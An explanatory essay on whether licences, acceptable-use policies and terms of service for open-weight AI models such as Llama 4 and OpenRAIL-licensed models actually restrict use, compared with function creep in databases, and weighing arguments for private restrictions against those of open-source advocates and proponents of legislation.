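# Do use restrictions on released AI models hold? Licences, safeguards and the record of repurposed databases

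## Open weights, use restrictions and function creep

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download and run on their own machines. Developers who publish such models often prohibit certain uses. Meta did this in April 2025 with Llama 4, a family of language models that can also read images. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits using the models for warfare, espionage, weapons development, harassment, fraud, malware, the operation of critical infrastructure and about twenty other purposes. Anyone who uses the models agrees to the policy.

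Databases usually come with a narrower promise, in which the builders state a purpose and rule out other uses unless someone reopens the question. Prescription drug monitoring programmes in the United States, for example, are state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* reports that they began as healthcare tools for prescribers. State laws later opened them to the police, and in many places they now serve as databases for criminal investigation. This kind of change is usually called function creep.

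Use restrictions on released models and purpose limits on databases are both promises about what other people will later do with something that has many uses. Restrictions on models are only a few years old, but databases have a much longer record of such promises being kept and broken, so they are a natural place to look for what makes such promises last. They are an imperfect guide, because a database normally stays with one custodian who can refuse or cut off access, and nobody has that control over a published model.

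### What a downloader gets

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of the two Llama 4 models, has 109 billion of them, according to its download page, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025). Ordinary software uses these numbers to turn an input into text, so anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without further help from the developer. Once compressed, Llama 4 Scout fits on a single data-centre chip, and smaller models need less hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post on the main site for sharing open models, recommends running a 30-billion-parameter Meta model from August 2026 locally, partly for privacy.

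Anyone who has the weights can also copy, rename, share or change them. People most often change them by fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. Fine-tuning can add a language or improve a skill, but it can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Meta expressly allows people to modify Llama 4 and describes them as "in the driver seat" in fitting safety to their own use. It supplies separate filter programs, such as Llama Guard, that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and it tells developers that they should install them. Someone who wants forbidden output can leave them out. To address this, the Llama 4 policy forbids people to circumvent or remove safety measures, a clause that does not appear in Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*.

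Meta states in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it has no access to inputs or outputs once someone has downloaded a Llama model. This is a reason for a hospital or a law firm to choose an open model, but it also means that Meta learns of a forbidden use only if the user publishes it or somebody else reports it. Meta's use policy ends with an email address for such reports.

The alternative is hosted access, where the weights stay on the servers of the developer or another provider. Every request passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can log it, refuse it or close the user's account. Many people also use open-weight models this way. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many others host Llama, and Meta notes that these hosts may add terms of their own. Whether anyone can monitor a person's use of Llama therefore depends on who controls the computer it runs on.

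### Licences, acceptable-use policies and terms of service

Developers write their rules into several kinds of document, and people often run them together.

The Llama 4 licence lets people use, copy, modify and distribute Meta's models free of charge, on conditions. Anyone who distributes a product that contains the model must display the words "Built with Llama", and a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. The use restrictions, which are rules about what people may do with the model, are in an acceptable-use policy that a single sentence makes part of the licence. A breach of the policy is therefore a breach of the licence, and Meta may end the agreement, after which the user must delete the model. Meta's earlier *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) uses the same arrangement.

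An acceptable-use policy lists the uses that a developer permits and prohibits. It binds people because a licence or contract refers to it, and would otherwise be little more than a statement of the developer's wishes. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models examined the policies of ten leading developers in 2023. Its *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Another 2024 paper with the same title distinguishes these policies from model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside a model. A model card may also list uses that the developer considers out of scope, but it has no legal force.

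Terms of service are the contract for using a service that somebody else runs, and they can restrict the use of a model even when its licence does not. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier versions of its Gemma models, made a list of prohibited uses part of the agreement for the weights, much as Meta did with Llama. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a release under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that mainly requires people to keep certain notices and sets no limits on use. People who use Gemma 4 through Google's own servers, however, still have to follow a list of prohibited uses. When an amateur programmer asked about this on Google's developer forum, in Dawid_M's *GEMMA API. Important question*, the reply was that Google's terms of service and Prohibited Use Policy applied because the programmer was using Google's interface and had not downloaded the weights.

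Only a minority of downloadable models have use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, about 12%, or roughly 79,000, had a responsible-use licence, which allows free use and sharing but lists forbidden uses, while 61.5% had an open-source licence without such a list. These figures give an abandoned student project the same weight as a model with millions of users, and the restricted group includes some of the most widely used families, such as Llama.

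### What function creep means

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper on the concept. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the proper activity of a data-processing system.

A system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The glossary entry *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which a person can use to crush a skull but whose function is to hit nails. The same entry raises the question of who decides what a system's proper activity is, which Koops's wording leaves open. The term *data-processing system* is broader than "database" and would also cover a running AI model.

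A *transformative* change is a change of kind. A prescription database that takes in more pharmacies has grown, but one that detectives search has become a different kind of system, even if its records are the same. A change can happen *imperceptibly* without being secret. Koops lists slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness among the connotations of "creep". In all four, each step looks like a small extension, so nobody treats the steps together as a new kind of system. The change is *therewith contestable* because a debate that should have happened did not.

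This also distinguishes function creep from ordinary innovation. People find new uses for old systems all the time, and many of those uses are welcome. For Koops, the problem is partly the change itself and partly the failure to acknowledge it as a transformation that calls for discussion. On a strict reading, a new use that people openly propose, debate and adopt is not function creep, even if one dislikes it. The prescription databases are hard to classify on this reading. State legislatures gave police access to them by explicit statute, so the change was hardly imperceptible, but a patient collecting a prescription may never have heard of the law.

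In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because developers build them to be repurposed. In Kornweitz's view, people who call creep an exception assume a control over use that nobody has. The argument is a reply to Koops, whose remedy is for those in charge of a system to assess it regularly and, when its function has crept, either justify the change or limit it.

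The objection has more force for language models than for databases. Meta says Llama 4 is intended for commercial and research use in multiple languages, a purpose so broad that few uses would depart from it. The developer of such a model cannot name a single permitted purpose, so it lists prohibited uses instead. The closest equivalents to function creep are then a use on that list or a quiet change to the list.

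The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the repurposing of databases of personal data through its purpose limitation principle. Under Article 5(1)(b), whoever collects such data must do so for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later process it in a way incompatible with them. The rule therefore allows new purposes that are compatible with the original ones, and *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) points out that the regulation never explicitly defines repurposing.

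### When a restriction holds

A restriction holds when it prevents a forbidden use that somebody wants and could carry out, stops that use once someone finds it, or penalises it. Many rules have never been broken only because nobody wanted to break them, and a ban on something a model cannot do doesn't test whether restrictions hold. McDuff and colleagues also ran an online tool that let people assemble their own responsible-use licences from a menu of clauses. Users chose clauses on warfare and on injury or death less often than others, and McDuff and colleagues suppose this was because such outcomes seemed unlikely from a model that generates text.

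Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that manages the City of Burlington's grid and is considering using Llama to do so, which Meta explains its policy prohibits. If the company went ahead anyway, the weights would still run on its computers, and Meta would not see them running. But an electric company has lawyers, regulators and insurers, and it may well drop the plan once somebody reads the terms. In that case the restriction has held, because the consequences of a breach would have been too serious. The same clause would not deter someone who meant to sabotage the grid. A restriction can therefore stop some users but not others, and those it stops are often the ones people were least worried about.

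When a developer cannot see how people use its model, an absence of known violations is as consistent with widespread breach as with full compliance. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software that scans code can help show that a restricted asset is in use, but it is much worse at showing what someone is using it for. Good evidence that a restriction holds has to come from cases where someone tried to break it, or seriously meant to, and met an obstacle.

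### Four ways to fail

Restrictions fail in four ways. Users ignore them, copies circulate without them, their author relaxes them, or the state overrides them.

Llama's ban on military use has failed in two of these ways, both covered in one TechRadar story. Researchers had found evidence that users in China were ignoring the ban and already using Llama for defence purposes. Meta, meanwhile, had relaxed the ban by offering Llama to US government agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, for national security work. Meta regarded only the Chinese use as a breach, since a developer may change its own rules. But the result was much the same for anyone who had relied on the ban to keep Llama out of military hands.

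A developer can also relax a restriction by leaving it off the next model, without changing the existing licence. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), the company's newer open-weight model is under Apache 2.0, as Gemma 4 is. People who use Llama 4 are still bound by its list of prohibited uses, but they can switch to a model without one.

Use restrictions can be lost in copying without anyone deciding to remove them. Under the flow-down clause in the Llama 4 licence, anyone who passes on the model, or a model derived from it, must include a copy of the agreement. But the file can be copied without the agreement, so the next recipient may never learn that there were terms. McDuff and colleagues counted more than a million models with no licence, though their count does not show how many of these descend from restricted models.

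The state can override a restriction through a legislature, court or agency, as US states did with the prescription databases, even if the custodian made the original promise sincerely. Kornweitz notes that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them overrule even purpose limitation, which is itself law, in the name of national security. The state has to go through the custodian to use a database, but it can download published weights like anyone else.

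People who want limits on released models disagree about where to put them, and some people want no private limits at all. Some favour licences that restrict use, but opponents argue that developers should not set such rules or cannot enforce them. Others would leave prohibitions to legislation, and still others would build limits into the models or into how people access them.

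## The case for licences that restrict use

Developers who worry about how others might use a model can keep it private or publish it without restrictions. Supporters of responsible-use licences propose a middle course, in which the developer publishes the model but forbids a short list of uses. The idea dates from 2018, and *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument for it. Intellectual property law already lets authors attach conditions when they share their work, so developers can restrict uses now, without waiting for legislation.

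The best-known licences of this kind descend from one that BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote in 2022 for its multilingual language model BLOOM. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, the BLOOM licence was the first open licence specifically for a machine-learning model. BigScience soon adapted it into BigScience OpenRAIL-M (the M stands for "model"), which any developer can attach to any model. "Open" means that people may use, change and share the model free of charge, including commercially, as long as the restrictions stay attached.

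### One licence, clause by clause

BigScience (2022) starts with a grant modelled on permissive open-source licences. Anyone who receives the model gets a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute it, along with a patent licence.

Clause 5 then limits this by forbidding thirteen uses, which BigScience lists in an attachment, including harassment, harm to minors, impersonation without consent and discrimination on legally protected grounds. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, BigScience based the original list on BLOOM's model card, the opinions of BigScience's participants, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act. Clause 6 extends the rules to the model's output, so a user who generates a harmless text and later uses it to harass someone also breaches the licence.

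The flow-down clause obliges anyone who passes on the model to put the same restrictions into their own terms "as an enforceable provision" and to tell recipients about them. It also covers derivatives, which BigScience defines broadly enough to include a new model trained to imitate the original's output. In the RAIL Initiative's example, a company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot may sell it under its own licence, but that licence must contain the restrictions. Some open-source licences have a similar requirement, known as copyleft, that modified software carry the same freedoms as the original.

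BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although a developer normally has no connection to weights on somebody else's computer. The same clause requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Some users feared that this would force them onto worse versions, and a later variant of the licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the requirement.

The licence has no clause that ends it when someone breaks a use restriction. Its only termination provision withdraws the patent licence from people who bring certain patent lawsuits. A licensor could still sue for breach of contract, or argue that the grant never covered forbidden uses. The much tougher sample licence that Contractor and colleagues drafted lets the licensor terminate it, disable the software, demand the destruction of all copies and publish a notice of the violation for a year. BigCode,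 a related project for models that write code, later closed part of the gap by making compliance "a condition to the grants".

### Hard cases

One restriction forbids generating information for "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes". Read literally, it would forbid a legal-aid charity from running a chatbot that helps asylum seekers draft their statements. BigScience's own example is predicting that somebody will commit a crime, which suggests that the drafters meant to restrict officials who judge people rather than people defending themselves. But a police force that uses the model to summarise witness statements could argue for the same narrow reading, and the charity's lawyer cannot be sure that anyone would accept it.

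BigScience also forbids using a model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", with no exceptions. The ban covers both a website that sells fake cures and a hospital tool that drafts an explanation of a blood test for a doctor to check. Better wording can solve this problem. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven licences and gives a version of the medical clause that exempts supervised research and use under a medical professional's oversight.

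Another restriction bars people from placing generated content "in any context" without stating that a machine produced it, so someone who asks the model to write a birthday message would have to label the card. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that BigScience opened for comments, a user raised a serious concern about the original version of this clause. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion dropped the clause from their version of the licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. They also dropped the ban on impersonation, which BigScience had illustrated with deepfakes and which seems the most relevant clause for an image generator.

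The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post that explains the licence, invites people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for an exception. That is reasonable advice when the licensor is a company with a legal department. But a charity may have a model that has passed through several hands, each with its own licence terms, and may not know whose permission is enough.

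### The argument, premise by premise

Supporters of use restrictions start from what developers know about their models. Contractor and colleagues drafted licence clauses based on the weaknesses in published fact sheets for five small IBM models. One model forecast the weather from data on the north-eastern United States and did badly elsewhere, so they drafted a ban on using it for forecasts outside that region. A user might well miss this weakness, and the developer can warn about it with almost no effort.

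This premise is strong for narrow models and weaker for general ones. According to the OpenRAIL-M post, BigScience restricted uses because of either what users might intend or the technology's limits. A developer has special knowledge only of the limits. It knows more than a doctor about how often its model invents facts, but it has no particular expertise in harassment or defamation. Limits also change. Someone who retrained the weather model on Spanish data would have fixed the problem, yet the RAIL Initiative advises asking the licensor for a separate licence in such cases.

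The next premise is that law is slow. Contractor and colleagues point out that US regulators sued Facebook in December 2020 over purchases it had made in 2012 and 2014. McDuff and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that general laws cannot easily account for the faults of a particular model. For example, a translation system that makes many errors may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. The EU and California have passed AI laws since then, which weakens the premise but does not remove it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that the duties in those laws to disclose safety risks mainly cover models above a high threshold of training computation. Most models on Hugging Face are far smaller.

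A written rule also gives notice of what is forbidden. Companies' lawyers review software licences before staff may use the software, so Contractor and colleagues expect companies to police themselves to avoid expensive lawsuits. Kevin Klyman, who compared 30 developers' policies in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, also thinks companies will probably comply, but doubts that the policies do much to change what the average individual does. The restrictions may even deter companies that have no forbidden use in mind. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, BigCode redrafted BigScience's licence partly out of concern that legal teams would struggle to interpret the restrictions and would avoid the models.

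The most ambitious premise is that licences can establish norms. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, points to open-source software, where developers widely understand and respect what the common licences expect of them, whatever the detailed legal terms. A programmer who chooses the GPL, a copyleft licence, tells others to share their improvements in return. Muñoz Ferrandis hopes responsible-use licences will work the same way. The flow-down clause repeats the restrictions with every new version, each person who passes the model on can object to misuse, and in time everyone would know which uses the community rejects. The licence gives people the ability to enforce the restrictions, but enforcement, he writes, "is not a duty".

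The comparison with the GPL is limited. Other programmers benefit from published code and can notice when it isn't published, whereas someone who uses a model to screen asylum claims does so in private. A norm also has to be specific enough for people to tell when they have broken it. Contractor and colleagues recall the licence for JSON, a common data format, which says that people shall use the software "for Good, not Evil", and they observe that most users can probably convince themselves that they comply.

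Developers also don't yet agree on the norms. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across the 30 policies. Harassment appeared in 26 of the policies and weapons in only seven. The norms that the policies share are therefore mostly ones that already existed.

Finally, a use restriction gives a developer grounds to act against misuse. Under a permissive licence, the developer can complain but cannot point to a broken term. When a user does break a restriction, the RAIL Initiative suggests writing to them first, then asking the platform that hosts the offending model to remove it, and going to court only in exceptional cases. This should work best when the breach is visible on the platform, for example when somebody publishes a derivative without the restrictions. It is less clear who may act against people who misuse modified versions. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post on the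 licence's wording, asks whether BigScience could sue a harasser who used another company's modified version. It is also disputed whether a court would enforce the terms at all.

Supporters disagree about how much use restrictions depend on enforcement. "Licenses are only useful if they are enforced", wrote Contractor and colleagues, who feared that unenforced ones would give developers an easy way to look ethical. The OpenRAIL-M post, which Contractor co-wrote, says the restrictions deter people even without active enforcement, because a licensor might always enforce them. But a threat deters only people who think they might be caught. McDuff and colleagues, again including Contractor, warned in 2025 that cynicism about the licences might grow without better tools for tracking adherence. They suggest public complaint boards, digital fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks in its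 output. Fingerprints and watermarks could help to show which model produced a text, but not what somebody used it for.

### Who uses these licences

Supporters can point to real demand. The two studies by McDuff and colleagues give these figures for Hugging Face:

| Date | Models with a responsible-use licence | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
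| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

The number of models under licences that restrict use nearly doubled after January 2024, but their share halved because models under other licences multiplied faster. The real fall in share is probably a little larger, because the 2024 count left out some 3,600 models under the Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use, whereas the 2025 study grouped all licences with use restrictions together. The 2025 paper describes adoption as growing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share.

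Many of these publishers had little choice about the licence. McDuff and colleagues attributed the rise up to 2024 to a few prominent projects and their derivatives. Text-to-image models were the most common type under such licences because of Stable Diffusion, and anyone who published a modified version of it had to keep the restrictions. A hobbyist who trained it to draw in a new style counts as an adopter, just as BigScience does.

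Popular models are less likely to carry a licence that restricts use. In January 2024, responsible-use licences ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads. Two years later, Chae and colleagues found that 106 (21.2%) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences.

The licences people wrote with the online generator are better evidence of what developers want, because nobody had to use it. Between March 2024 and May 2025 users created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. Ten of the 25 available clauses were compulsory, so only the other fifteen show what users preferred. About half of the users added or varied clauses. The most popular clauses concerned deception, breaking the law and malware. However, the most common type of licence allowed only research, a much tighter limit than a list of forbidden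 uses. Many of these users evidently wanted to withhold commercial use as well as to prevent harm.

These counts measure which licences publishers attach to models, not whether users read them or whether anybody gave up a plan because of one.

### Standard clauses

In interviews for the 2024 study, four developers who had adopted responsible-use licences said they wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used. One said that licensing was "not our expertise" and that the team lacked the resources for it. McDuff and colleagues concluded that developers need standard clauses with room for variation, so that users can recognise the terms and a medical project can still add its own.

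The standards body IEEE had already started on this in 2019, and in November 2024 it approved a standard from a working group that Contractor chaired. IEEE (2025) published the 19-page standard as IEEE 2840. A licence that follows it must contain certain clauses and may add others. The standard also covers how licensors define their terms for derivative works. It sets out how to write a licence but leaves monitoring and enforcement to licensors.

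Chae and colleagues propose changing the most popular permissive licence instead. They would rewrite Apache 2.0 for AI models, add a standard acceptable-use policy and extend the licence beyond copyright to other rights. They argue that developers already combine Apache 2.0 with separate use policies that conflict with it. Alibaba's Qwen models, for instance, made up 19.2% of the top 500. They have permissive licences, but Alibaba also has a usage policy on its website that the model cards do not mention.

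*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a set of open models from Swiss developers, partly solves the problem of notice. The models use the Apache 2.0 licence, but people must agree to an acceptable-use policy before they can download the weights from Hugging Face, which records their agreement. People who download the models there can't claim they didn't know about the policy, though someone who gets a copy from a friend still can.

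Standard terms also overlook some concerns of groups with unusual needs. For *Terms of Care* (2026), researchers worked with three disability advocacy organisations to assemble licences for images that might train AI systems. The organisations used the clauses on permitted uses, safeguarding and community values to express these concerns. The researchers still concluded that a licence cannot guarantee appropriate use, and that monitoring, enforcement and consent need separate technical, organisational and legal support.

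## The case against private limits on use

The open-source movement rejected use restrictions long before anyone published a language model. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, decides which software licences count as open source. Its Open Source Definition bars discrimination against persons or groups (point 5) and against fields of endeavour (point 6). A licence that forbids geneticists to run the software, for example, does not qualify.

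Responsible-use licences and Meta's licence deliberately break point 6 of the Open Source Definition. When Meta described Llama 2 as open source, the Open Source Initiative objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* to both the limit on very large companies and the acceptable-use policy. It argued that people should be able to decide how and where to use a technology without having to deal with another party. It did not dispute Meta's right to set limits, only its use of the term "open source". A year later, it reached the same verdict on Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

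### Freedom to run a program for any purpose

The free-software movement is older and argues on moral grounds that users should control their software. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, its founder, Richard Stallman, calls the freedom to run a program as you wish "freedom 0" and argues that conditions on use are either useless or wrong.

A licence term against fraud is unnecessary where fraud is already a crime. A term against torture would fail because the developer would have to enforce it through the courts of the state that does the torturing, and Stallman notes that American courts have dismissed victims' lawsuits on grounds of national security. The remaining restrictions would cover private activities on which people disagree. For example, the animal-rights group PETA once proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spine.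 Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and would not want PETA to decide the matter for him.

Many of the prohibitions in model licences fit one of these groups. Llama's ban on fraud repeats the law, and Meta relaxed its ban on military use once the American government became a customer. But Stallman does not address harmful, legal conduct that private companies would give up if a contract required it. For example, a lender might use a model to guess which applicants are pregnant in a country where that is legal. Supporters of responsible-use licences have such cases in mind.

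Stallman also worries that restrictions would accumulate. An operating system has hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could rely on the whole system for any task. AI products have fewer parts, but the maker of a voice assistant that combines a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser would have to obey all three lists. Stallman predicts that most users would switch to proprietary systems. That is less likely with AI, because companies that sell hosted access also forbid some uses and can cut off people who disobey. Users can more easily switch to an open model without restrictions, and developers now release plenty of these. McDuff and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted use of its V3 model but soon afterwards released R1 under the permissive MIT licence.

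A comparison with pens underlies the practical points. People can use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, yet nobody thinks the manufacturer should control what they write. Supporters of restrictions could reply that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than users do. That is a reason to warn users, but to justify a prohibition, the developer also has to claim that it should decide how they use the model.

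Stallman accepts that developers may influence use by choosing which features to write. That approach works better for a text editor than for a language model, because many of a model's abilities come from its training data and nobody chose them one by one.

The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, applied these ideas to responsible-use licences in April 2026. *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reposts the summary, in which the foundation calls any licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". In the longer passages in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation argues that these licences do not require developers to supply what users need to control a model, such as the training data, the training settings and the source code. A company can therefore present a model as ethical and still use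 it to exercise power over people.

This is a fair complaint about marketing, but it applies equally to weights released under MIT or Apache 2.0 without code or data. The foundation accepts licence conditions that protect the next user's freedom and rejects those that narrow it. It recommends strong copyleft, for example, and urges authors to entrust their copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce it.

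### What counts as an open model

In 2024, the Open Source Initiative extended its principles to AI in version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. People must be free to use a system for any purpose, and to study, change and share it. The developer must release the weights, the training and evaluation code and, where possible, the training data. Llama doesn't meet the definition because its licence restricts use. Most models under Apache 2.0 or MIT licences have no such restrictions but still don't meet it, because their developers withhold the code or data. McDuff and colleagues say that very few models qualify.

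The Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other shared software projects, has asked less of developers. It wrote the OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) licence with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. Its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) explains that existing licences either did not suit models or excluded certain users and uses. OpenMDW has no list of forbidden uses, and a single text covers the weights, code, data and documentation in a release. Developers need not include all of these, as LexBlog notes, so a company can publish only the weights under OpenMDW without meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

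Version 1.1 of the licence was released on 28 May 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use it for future releases of four model families, including its Nemotron language models. That August, in *For Approval*, the foundation's Mike Dolan asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence and affirmed that it did not discriminate against persons or fields of endeavour. Meta helped write the licence, although its own Llama models carried a long list of prohibited uses.

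Supporters of use restrictions accept much of this. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* states that its licences "ARE NOT OPEN SOURCE" and advises developers who prefer an open-source licence to choose one. It still calls OpenRAIL licences "open". On this view, openness is a matter of degree, and a restricted model is much more open than one that stays on a company's servers.

The reply is a good one when the developer would otherwise have withheld the model. It is weaker when the developer would have published anyway, as Google and Meta have since done with unrestricted models. It also leaves a practical problem, which the RAIL Initiative acknowledges, that nobody may release a model derived from an OpenRAIL one under an open-source licence, because the restrictions have to stay. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran into a similar problem with Dolma, a collection of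 training text that it first published under a licence with use restrictions. It later moved Dolma to a permissive licence, which, according to McDuff and colleagues, enabled it to release its OLMo language models under Apache 2.0.

### Who should make the rules

The Free Software Foundation also objects on political grounds. Slashdot's *FSF* reports its January 2025 verdict that the Llama 3.1 licence purports to give Meta powers that belong to elected legislatures. Singhal (2024), of the Free Software Foundation Europe, likewise wants regulators, not software licences, to check that people use AI ethically.

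Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, make this case most fully in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They first argue that copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor its output. If so, a developer that restricts their use by contract is claiming control over something the law leaves free for everyone, much as if a dictionary publisher told readers how they could use a word. Henderson and Lemley call this "quasi-copyright".

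Henderson and Lemley are most critical of terms that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Midjourney all barred customers from using their services to build competing models. Meta barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other language models, though it dropped this rule with Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley see some hypocrisy in these terms, since AI companies defend training on the public's data as fair use. They also expect companies to enforce them long before the terms against harmful use, because they have a commercial incentive to. They think the law has better reasons to refuse to enforce the anti-competitive terms, but anyone who wants courts to enforce contractual bans on harassment has to accept that companies will also sue to stop competitors.

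The terms may also deter honest research. Llama 3.2's policy forbids removing safety measures and has no exemption for researchers, who must remove a safeguard to test how easily it can be removed. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned users whose knowing copyright infringement cost it money that it would "come find You and collect that money". Researchers were then studying whether image models reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney removed the sentence after they complained. These examples show that researchers notice and resent the terms, although nobody has counted the projects they abandoned. The effect is likely to be strongest at universities, which have lawyers and reputations to protect. Henderson and Lemley fear that the terms will hold such researchers back "while not impeding bad actors".

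They would have statutes separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They concede that legislatures can make bad rules too, and they oppose proposals to ban open models, but they argue that regulation at least "is subject to a political process and public oversight". They admit to being of two minds, because the American constitution prevents the government from banning much hate speech and disinformation, whereas a private contract might succeed. For that reason, they would welcome the enforcement of some narrow responsible-use terms. The same fact would alarm the Free Software Foundation, because a company would be imposing a rule on the public that an elected government may not.

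Licence advocates answer that legislation lags behind the technology. McDuff and colleagues (2024) agree that governments are best placed to deal with AI in the long run, and offer licences as a way to cover the gap until then. One well-known harm is a counterexample. Many people have altered open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the licences for those models almost universally forbid. By late 2024 no developer had sued anyone over it, according to Henderson and Lemley. San Francisco's city attorney had sued the operators of websites that made such pictures, under an existing California law on unfair business practices.

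McDuff and colleagues add that developers may want their own restrictions where they feel government regulation is too weak. This reason doesn't depend on how quickly governments act, because a legislature may have considered a use and decided to allow it. A developer who forbids that use anyway overrules the legislature's decision for everyone who accepts the licence.

### A clause about medical advice

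Someone who accepts private restrictions in principle may still doubt that anyone can draft them well. In a July 2023 blog post, "AI Licensing Can't Balance Open with Responsible", the lawyer Kate Downing argued that the restrictions in responsible-use licences were so vague that courts would probably refuse to enforce some of them. A broad clause can also prohibit legitimate work while wrongdoers ignore it.

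OpenRAIL-M's ban on giving medical advice or interpreting medical results can stop useful projects without stopping fraud. If a diabetes charity wanted a chatbot to explain blood-sugar readings in Bengali, its lawyer might read the clause and stop the project. A man selling fake cancer cures online would never open the licence. A woman who asked a model on her own laptop about her cholesterol might or might not be in breach, depending on whether people can provide advice to themselves, and nobody would find out. Henderson and Lemley regard blanket bans on medical diagnosis as arguably harmful to society, especially if they spread. The OpenRAIL-M ban has already spread to the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

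Narrower wording helps somewhat. Henderson and Lemley quote OpenAI's policy of January 2024, which forbade tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the user disclosed that AI was involved. A hospital could comply easily. The charity could comply if it paid a nurse to check the answers, which might be reasonable to ask. Meta's Llama 2 policy forbade only the unauthorised or unlicensed practice of medicine. That wording would probably allow the charity's use, but it adds little to existing law, as in Stallman's example of fraud. None of the three wordings would stop the man with the fake cures.

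Two days after Downing's post, Kyle Mitchell, another lawyer who writes about software licences, asked in *Vague No Ops* (Mitchell, 2023) where she had found a rule that vague terms drop out of contracts. Courts strike down vague criminal laws because people have to obey those laws whether they agree to them or not. When a contract is unclear, courts normally work out what it means, and they only rarely void the whole agreement.

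Mitchell also thinks that broad terms work. He writes that they have "splash damage" because careful companies keep well away from anything the words might cover. IBM repeatedly asked for waivers from the "Good, not Evil" rule in the JSON licence, although it presumably intended no harm. Mitchell has the stronger argument about contract law, but his evidence that vague terms deter people is also evidence that they deter people with harmless purposes. A company like IBM can ask for a waiver, but the diabetes charity will probably just drop the chatbot.

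Advocates propose standard clauses as a remedy. One of the developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed in 2024 said it was hard for anyone to know the difference between "license A and B". If every licence used the same medical clause, lawyers would learn how to read it, and a court ruling on one licence would settle the others. So far developers have mostly written their own clauses. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues found that licences had much in common, but BigScience, Meta and Google each forbade harassment in different words. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, says open-weight licences are increasingly customised, with rules on commercial use, acceptable use, volume and branding. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the open-source software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar, restrictive and badly drafted licences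 create a legal risk that real open-source licences do not.

Permissive licences have an advantage that better drafting of use restrictions cannot remove. Companies already know Apache 2.0 and MIT, and neither requires them to classify how they use a model. Even with a standard medical clause, a charity's lawyer would have to decide whether explaining a blood-sugar reading counts as medical advice.

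## The case for limits set by law

Many opponents of private restrictions would have legislatures set the limits. A statute binds people who never saw a licence. Public officials can enforce it even if the model's licence allows every use, and they have powers that a developer lacks, such as seizing a website.

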